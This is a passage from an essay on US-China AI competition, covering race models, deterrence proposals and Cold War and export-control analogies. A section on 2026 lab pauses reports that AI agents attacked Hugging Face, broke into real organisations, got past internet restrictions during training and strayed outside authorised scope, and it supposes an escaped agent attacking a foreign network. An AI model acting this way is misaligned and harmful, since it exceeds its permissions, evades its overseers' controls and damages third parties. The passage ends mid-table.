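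In the two-team formula, a leader's safety level can fall even as its lead grows. Suppose tighter export controls raise the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but also convince Beijing that losing would be much worse, so that e rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The safety level the leader can maintain then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody knows the real values, but export controls could have both effects.

The state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal in Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American hegemony. A state newspaper would probably have criticised almost any such proposal from an American company, but Beijing does have a reason for suspicion, because China would be accepting limits while its rivals restrict its access to chips.

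Rendall and colleagues point to another danger that the race model leaves out. Two countries could each believe they had the advantage in a crisis, because governments can't count AI capability as easily as they count missiles. A race would also encourage armies to automate more decisions, leaving leaders less time to correct mistakes. Taiwan increases the danger because it produces most advanced chips and is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China.

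Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China stood by while the United States gained a decisive advantage, and if the American government actually used the lead for safety. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

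### The Manhattan Trap and mutual sabotage

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence. Supporters of such a programme usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, China would have good reason to attack the programme before it succeeded. They add that rushing would make it easier to lose control of the AI, and that success would give a few Americans a dangerous amount of power.

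They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is in how a country ranks the outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | Best | Second best |
| Both hold back | Second best | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back and the other races | Worst | Worst |

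In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so inspections that build that confidence can solve the problem.

The argument depends on how dangerous it is to win the race. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful companies can build powerful AI safely may still most prefer to race while rivals hold back. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may disagree about the danger, and if either sees a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone won't be enough for both to slow down. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspections based on counting large data centres much less reliable.

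Katzke and Futerman rely on trust, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of mutual sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities. In the race model, a credible threat of sabotage would make a lead less valuable, which would reduce the reward for taking risks to get one.

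Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would reliably deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, and David Abecassis of MIRI listed changes the proposal would need before it met the usual conditions for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on a missile launch being unmistakable and on a response that would destroy the attacker's country. A dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside, and sabotage might delay it by only weeks. A government could act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it didn't. The threat also gives laboratories a reason to hide their work, which would make inspections harder.

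### What the laboratories did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. The table draws on the companies' statements and on reports by Axios, Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

| Company | Announced or reported | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement-learning training for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
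| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had got past internet restrictions during training |
| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

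The Associated Press links OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed American government websites, so the immediate cause is not entirely clear. But each time, OpenAI paused in response to failures in its own systems, not because it had calculated that it was far enough ahead to slow down.

The race model would not have predicted these pauses, because the leading American laboratories are nearly tied. They probably happened because carrying on had become bad for business. A company whose agents have attacked another business risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers well before any catastrophe. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is less than a third of the roughly seven weeks that an American laboratory typically keeps the overall lead.

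Rivals did not respond to OpenAI's pauses with a general slowdown. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic paused to fix its own problems. It then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI announced its broadest pause, and Google presented Gemini 4 eight days later. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

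Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and matched one of Anthropic's promises, saying OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments for xAI. By December, according to Mowshowitz, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Competition thus hindered the inspections that an agreement to slow down would need.

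Both promises involve much less sacrifice than giving up a release. Equal limits would also suit companies that are already ahead, since they would make it harder for weaker rivals to catch up. Amodei's warning may still be sincere, but a major sacrifice that no incident had forced on the company would be much stronger evidence that a laboratory will slow down when it can.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

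President Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, stressed the importance of keeping America's lead over China. Yet Axios reported that on 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

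An incident channel could help even if neither country slows down. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack, and Beijing might believe it. That would reduce the risk of an accident leading to conflict. It would do little about the pressure to cut corners, because neither side would have to reveal or limit what it was training.

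Other disputes, including the one over the DeepSeek ban, have already strained the relationship. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail. The research would help whichever country first built superintelligence to control it, and neither country would have to give up a lead to take part. The two governments would still have to separate safety methods from methods that make models more capable, and in reinforcement learning the same technique often improves both safety and capability.

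## What the bomb, the missile gap and the Moon landing do and do not teach

Many proposals for AI policy borrow from the Cold War and the years just before it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Other writers draw on arms-control treaties or the race to the Moon. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz argues that even the differences between the two technologies, which critics often cite as a reason not to compare them, can be instructive because they may show why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

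### A test for comparisons

A comparison between AI and a historical case supports only the conclusions that depend on a feature the two share. Testing the comparison means naming that feature and checking that both cases have it.

Soviet spies stole the design of the American bomb, and it is reasonable to expect leaks of American AI secrets too, because in both cases one person can carry away valuable knowledge. A secret of model training may take up only a few sentences. But the four years the Soviet Union took to catch up are not a good guide to how long the leader in AI will stay ahead, because that delay depended largely on how long the Soviet Union needed to make plutonium.

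| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1942–49 | Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Moon landing, 1961–69 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | One state programme in each country | States and their contractors | States and their contractors | Competing private laboratories |
| How secret | Almost entirely | Soviet numbers hidden | American programme public, Soviet one hidden | Products public; many methods and unreleased models hidden |
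| How knowledge leaks | Spies | Captured German engineers and rockets, later spies | Little that affected the result | Papers, open weights, distillation, job changes, theft |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None that stopped either side | Very large rockets | Advanced chips |
| Finish line | A working bomb | None | A crew on the Moon and safely back | None that everyone accepts |
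| Can progress be counted? | Yes, in tests and bombs | Yes, in launchers, once satellites could see them | Yes, in public firsts | Partly, in test scores and chips |
| Civilian value | Nuclear power, years later | Satellite launches | Some science and technology | Large and immediate |

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the weapon. On 16 July 1945 a test explosion in New Mexico showed that the plutonium design worked, which made it clear that the project had reached its goal.

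The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the United States. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes this as unexpectedly quick, and the CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But Fuchs could not supply the plutonium itself, so Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reportedly said that uranium seized in Germany saved about a year.

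AI also combines ideas that spread easily with materials that are scarce. A Chinese laboratory can learn an American method within months and still lack the accelerators to use it on the same scale. But a partial supply of chips is more useful than a partial supply of plutonium, which was close to all-or-nothing. Half of the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb was not enough to build another like it, while a laboratory with half as many chips can still train a somewhat weaker model, or rent more chips abroad. This helps explain why the Soviet Union took four years to catch up, while the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind.

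Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the spying in 2022, argued that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would let key ideas out, so rivals in AI would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety work just before AI becomes very powerful, which is when some people propose to do much of it because researchers will know more about AI by then. Ord's conclusion does rest on a feature the cases share, the leaking of ideas, and AI laboratories publish and sell far more than Los Alamos did.

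The American nuclear monopoly also brought less power than its length might suggest. The United States was the only nuclear state in 1948, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin. This is some evidence that being first does not bring dominance, though it is limited because the United States had only about 50 bombs that year and needed time to make more, while an AI developer can copy a finished model onto every chip it owns.

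### An AI project on the same model

The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others.

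Despite its name, this would not be a single state laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a more dramatic version, in which the government sends chips and top researchers to a desert compound. They argue that China could see the compound by satellite and might attack it rather than accept American dominance. Katzke and Futerman also stress this danger in *The Manhattan Trap*. The commission does not recommend a compound, but a declared race to AGI could alarm Beijing wherever the chips were.

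The comparison with 1942 is weakest on money. No company would have built an atomic bomb for profit, so the state had to pay. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about 2% of GDP in 2026, although not all of it on AI. Public money would add to an existing investment boom.

The goal is also much less clear. The commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are different standards, and neither has a single test, so a programme's leaders could declare success early or keep changing the goal.

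A DX rating would do little about the shortage of chips. It could put the project ahead of other American buyers in Nvidia's queue, but it would not add packaging capacity at TSMC in Taiwan. It might help more with electrical transformers and other equipment that American factories make. Wartime secrecy would be hard to repeat, because Congress would debate the budget in public and many of the researchers are Chinese nationals who could not easily get security clearances.

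A state project could have two advantages. The government could protect weights and methods better than most companies do, and merging the American laboratories would end the race between them, giving the combined team a larger lead and so more time for safety work. The commission's contracts would not merge the laboratories, so they would not bring the second advantage. The Manhattan Project is therefore a better argument for guarding secrets and securing scarce equipment than for a publicly funded race to AGI.

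When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, he compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme uses AI and the national laboratories' data to speed up scientific research, and does not aim to build AGI.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning that a race can continue after the rival proves to be far behind. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The project carried on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

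### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

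Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, include a comparison of the intelligence forecast approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
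| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts could detect missile tests and make rough guesses about factory capacity, but they had almost no evidence of launch sites. They were largely right about the technology but wrongly assumed that Moscow would deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing. That missile was too cumbersome, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better model.

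The military services' interests also affected the estimates. Later in 1960 the Air Force forecast about 200 launchers for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. The CIA's figure was 150, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memo. Bird and Bird point out that the services knew these estimates would affect their budgets, and the Air Force, which ran America's bombers and ICBMs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet force. But even the lowest estimate was 12 times the actual number, so self-interest was not the only cause of the error.

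Satellites gradually settled the matter. The first fully successful flight of the CORONA programme, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts expected new sites to have eight launchers per complex, so the Air Force's figure of 185 launchers implied about 23 complexes. Analysts should have found roughly 12 of these in the areas they could see. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some still under construction.

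That month's revised estimate, Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and put the number at 50. The estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

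Bird and Bird conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the missile gap was in America's favour. By then Washington had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in response to the Soviet launches of 1957, and it did not stop when estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967, and five years later the Soviet Union had about 1,600. Moscow would probably have built several hundred anyway, but the American build-up gave it a reason to build more, so racing against an overestimated rival can help to make that rival stronger.

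The United States could overestimate China's AI progress as it once overestimated the Soviet missile force, because companies and agencies can again gain from alarming estimates. But much of China's AI capability is public. Anyone with enough accelerators could test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had posted the weights, whereas Washington had no such access to Soviet missiles. Evaluators still disagree by several months about how far behind a Chinese model is, but they can't make an error as large as mistaking four missiles for 200.

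The missile gap parallel works better for the parts of AI competition that remain hidden. Outsiders can't count a rival's unreleased models, and estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China vary even more widely than the missile forecasts did. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what is being trained there. American officials also have to guess whether Beijing has decided to race to AGI, and much of the error in 1960 came from a wrong guess about what Moscow had decided.

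Better information might also reassure people less than it did in 1961. CORONA revealed a large American lead, while tests of AI models show a small one. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two rivals take more risks when they learn that they are nearly level. Good measurements could persuade Washington that it was not racing a secret Chinese crash programme, but they would not reassure laboratories that are nearly tied.

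### The Moon landing

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the American public in October 1957. Ryan and Keeley show that it did not surprise the US government, which knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of that year. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits in a way he may not have intended, because specialists had been able to read DeepSeek's report on the underlying V3 model for a month. In both cases, the public reacted as it did mostly because people had not been paying much attention.

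The space race was largely about prestige. Hatz cites a 2022 study by Joslyn Barnhart that uses the race to show how the desire for status drives technological competition, and suggests parallels with the United States and China. Political leaders wanted achievements that the world could see and understand. After the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project with dramatic results that America could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a crewed Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both countries would have to start almost from the beginning.

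Kennedy could therefore pick a finish line that suited his side. AI developers do this on a smaller scale when they publish results from the tests on which their models do best. But no AI result is as clear as a crew's return from the Moon. If an American laboratory announced AGI tomorrow, its competitors would dispute the definition and keep working.

Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and political interest soon faded. NASA cancelled three of the remaining missions in 1970, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. The agency's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four test flights, and the Soviet Union turned to space stations. Losing the race to the Moon hurt Soviet prestige but left the country's missiles and its status as a superpower intact. In 1975 the two countries docked spacecraft in orbit.

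People kept needing communications and weather satellites after the space race ended, and frontier AI resembles those satellites more than Apollo in this respect. Companies would keep paying for better models even if both governments lost interest in being first, so the fall in spending after Apollo is a poor guide to what would follow an AI milestone.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews a book that draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period. Its author, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, praises American presidents for balancing defence with international cooperation. Their efforts led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on limits in the middle of a race. However, neither side gave up much, since missiles on the ground were more useful than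 bombs in orbit and nobody could make money from owning the Moon. Limits on frontier AI would reduce companies' sales and might reduce governments' military power. Chesterman thinks Harding exaggerates when she calls AI a blank sheet for global norms.

### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons unusually fast in response to each other. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. The main reason, which Matthijs Maas gave in 2019, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives the leading companies and that they are not building weapons. It also argues that there are so many ways to measure success that people can support almost any claim about who is ahead by choosing the right measures.

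Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, opens *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with "There is no AI arms race." In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks the real contest is over which military has a culture that lets it adopt the technology successfully.

AI's small share of the budget doesn't rule out an arms race, though, because the definition depends on growth. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024. If China's armed forces were doing the same, and each side was responding to the other, military AI would fit the definition quite well. Maas, Scharre and several other scholars in Hatz's review accept that an arms race in particular military uses is possible.

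Scharre also warns that believing in an arms race can be dangerous even if there isn't one, because armies may cut testing short and deploy unsafe systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to recommending this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes him as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Scharre prefers a comparison with the industrial revolution. Figures from his article, republished by CNAS (2021), show how far it shifted power. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. Like AI, industrial technology had wide civilian uses and no finish line. The comparison suggests that a country could lose a great deal by adopting AI slowly. But the shift took more than a century, so it gives little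 support to the idea that a few months' lead at the frontier will decide the outcome.

### The case for the nuclear comparison

Defenders of the comparison mostly look to nuclear history for strategies, without claiming that AI is a kind of bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues think comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss AI's potential for mass destruction. The strategies they draw from nuclear history include deterrence between great powers and controls that keep dangerous materials from terrorists. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, expresses a wish for someone to do for AI what Henry Kissinger did for nuclear weapons. Ideas about how to use a new weapon can matter as much as its design. The paper notes that Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe, although academic theorists never accepted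 it.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Like the Baruch Plan, Dario Amodei's call for pacing proposes limits while the United States is ahead, and the *Global Times* objected to it on much the same grounds. Beijing would probably refuse any agreement that would freeze the American lead, but two cases are too few to show that cooperation must wait until China has caught up.

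Treating chips like uranium works less well. Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, support controls on computing power but point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They add that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights, which lets others use the model without the chips that trained it. AI chips also have far more ordinary buyers than enriched uranium does. The Cold War controls on computers and machine tools are a closer precedent for a government that wants to keep such goods from a rival without ruining the companies that sell them.

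## Earlier attempts to keep a technology from rivals

Long before the Cold War, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Western governments later restricted exports of computers, and the United States also restricted exports of encryption software. None of these controls stopped rivals permanently, but some delayed them much longer than others did.

### Britain's textile machines

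Parliament banned the export of frames for knitting stockings in the 1690s. By 1799 it had passed ten major laws against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). The textile laws eventually covered cotton, wool, linen and silk.

Workers left anyway. Samuel Slater spent seven years in an English cotton mill, rising from apprentice to overseer. He decided to emigrate after reading that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a machine builder, and left in 1789. That December the Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown hired him. Slater found that Brown's machines would not work, so he and local mechanics built new ones, which were running a year later, as the National Park Service recounts.

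A machine was much less useful without a mechanic who understood it. Someone sent a spinning mule, a newer type of machine, from England to Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it there failed. Jeremy concludes in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* that cotton technology spread between Britain, France and the United States mainly through migrant artisans.

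Britain let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept its ban on exporting many machines, with licences for exceptions. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. When customs officers seized some of the pieces, the owners could often buy them back cheaply, because nobody else wanted an incomplete machine. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, described this to Parliament in August 1843, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. Smugglers could insure themselves against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post that summarises Jeremy's research.

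Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine, the water frame, in 1769, and America had it 21 years later. The laws caused only part of that delay. American merchants also had to find capital and mechanics, and the country fought a war of independence in the meantime. Jeremy considers secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology, and many mill owners kept strangers out regardless of the law.

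By 1843 the machinery ban achieved very little. Gladstone said that foreign mills had once paid 50% more than British ones for smuggled machines, but now paid 20% to 30% more for machines made abroad. After freight and import duties, free exports would make machines only 5% to 10% cheaper for them. Opponents of repeal had themselves put machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods, so a foreign mill's costs would fall by at most:

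`5% × (5% to 10%) = 0.25% to 0.5%`

British machine makers were losing business. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, an unusually good year. A group of British manufacturers expected £300,000 of orders if Parliament relaxed the export ban and £30,000 if it did not. Parliament repealed the ban the same month.

Charles Hindley, who represented a cotton-spinning town, thought the government could have enforced the ban by making manufacturers list every machine they built. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes a policy that became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. This supports Gladstone's view of the final years, but it doesn't show that the earlier laws had no effect. When only a few people could build a machine, stopping one of them from leaving the country could matter a great deal.

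### CoCom and the Soviet copy of IBM's computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each member enforced the lists through its own laws. It lasted until 1994. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* treats CoCom's limits on computers as a forerunner of today's chip controls.

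The Soviet Union could get designs much more easily than machines. V.K. Levin led the preliminary project for a Soviet family of computers, later called Ryad. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, he recalls that Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals for IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had no operating system comparable to IBM's, but its engineers could use IBM's software if they reproduced the design exactly. The government chose this plan at the end of 1969.

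The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's. CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that IBM's documents helped the Soviet engineers more than the IBM computers they studied. It also describes several reasons why the copies took so long:

- IBM had written its lowest-level software for its own circuits, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones.
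- Soviet factories couldn't reproduce a Texas Instruments circuit exactly and had to add a transistor to reach similar speeds.
- One model had circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western articles praised such boards. American designers typically used no more than four for similar boards, since each extra layer caused more defects.
- Adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them.

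Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind its rival, because engineers who copy finished products can start each generation only after the leader has completed it. If they change the design too much, it can no longer run the software that made it worth copying. The CIA expected that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would widen the lag from seven years to about 15.

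Historians disagree about whether the Soviet decision to copy IBM's system was the main mistake. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes the political and personal struggles around it. Levin thinks Malinovsky overstates the importance of the choice between IBM's system and a British one, because the two were similar. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified archives to show that the government ignored alternatives from leading scientists. But they also find that the Soviet Union was falling further behind before it chose to copy, so copying can't explain the whole lag.

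It is just as hard to tell how much of the lag CoCom caused. The embargo made Western computers and production equipment harder to buy, but the CIA also blamed poor Soviet supply and maintenance, which the embargo had not caused. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to dead ends. East Germany gained more from espionage. Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) estimates that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without it. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level.

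The controls also hurt American companies. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that they reduced sales by $9.3 billion and employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The lost sales equalled about 0.2% of American GDP. The panel found little benefit to national security and wanted American controls to match those of the country's allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The Pentagon rejected the findings. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, which argues for strict controls, cites a Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The two estimates measure different things, and both depend on guesses about what would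 have happened without the controls.

### Japan and the American chip industry

In the 1980s, America's strongest competitor in chips was Japan, an ally. Japanese companies already had much of the technology, so the United States mostly restricted how they sold their chips. Texas Instruments had licensed its patents in return for permission to manufacture in Japan, and Japanese companies had invested heavily and done their own research. In 1982 the FBI also caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets.

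By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, and Intel had given up making it. In a September 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. A side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

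Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing together. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies matched it. SEMATECH soon focused on helping American suppliers of chipmaking machines, which were losing customers to Japanese rivals.

American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993, but economists disagree about how much the policy helped. Intel's success with microprocessors had little to do with DRAM prices. SEMATECH's supporters credit it with improving cooperation between chipmakers and their suppliers. But GCA, an American lithography company it supported, closed in 1993. In a 1996 study, Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members spent about 9% less on research than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they no longer duplicated each other's work.

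The trade agreement raised memory prices for American computer makers. The higher prices also helped a company from a third country, South Korea's Samsung, which overtook the Japanese DRAM makers in the 1990s. A third country also benefited in lithography. In the late 1990s, American national laboratories shared their EUV research with ASML, but US officials objected to giving Nikon the same access. This helped make the Netherlands, rather than Japan, the home of the only EUV supplier.

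### Encryption software

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could easily get approval for ordinary software if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit web browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tried them all would need this many times as long to break the American version:

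`2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26`

Strong encryption reached other countries despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program legally. In a separate case in 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

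US export controls on encryption delayed determined users by days at most, but ordinary users by years. Most foreigners never installed PGP and kept using weak browsers, although a French researcher broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days in 1995. People who call the controls a failure usually have the determined users in mind, but an intelligence agency that mainly wanted to read ordinary traffic might well have been satisfied. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who have written a history of the dispute, argue that the rules also slowed the spread of strong encryption inside the United States, because companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and export versions of their products.

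American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Many websites and browsers also still supported the weak export-grade encryption after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

### Qian Xuesen

Sometimes a government hands expertise to a rival. Qian Xuesen came from China to study in the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and he lost his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, the authorities stopped him. They ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for about five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. The United States let him go in 1955, after China released 11 captured American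 airmen.

Qian soon led China's missile research. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, called letting him go "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian's contribution is uncertain, because the Soviet Union gave China missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960. Iris Chang's biography credits him more with organising the programme and training its engineers than with particular designs. That would explain why the five-year delay did so little good. What he knew about American rockets went out of date, but he still knew how to run a large research programme.

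### People, machines, designs and code

These cases resemble different parts of today's competition:

| What a government controlled | Earlier case | Rough effect on others | Closest restriction today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | British artisans; Qian | America waited 21 years for the water frame, for several reasons; Qian's knowledge aged by five years | China's travel approvals; American visa rules |
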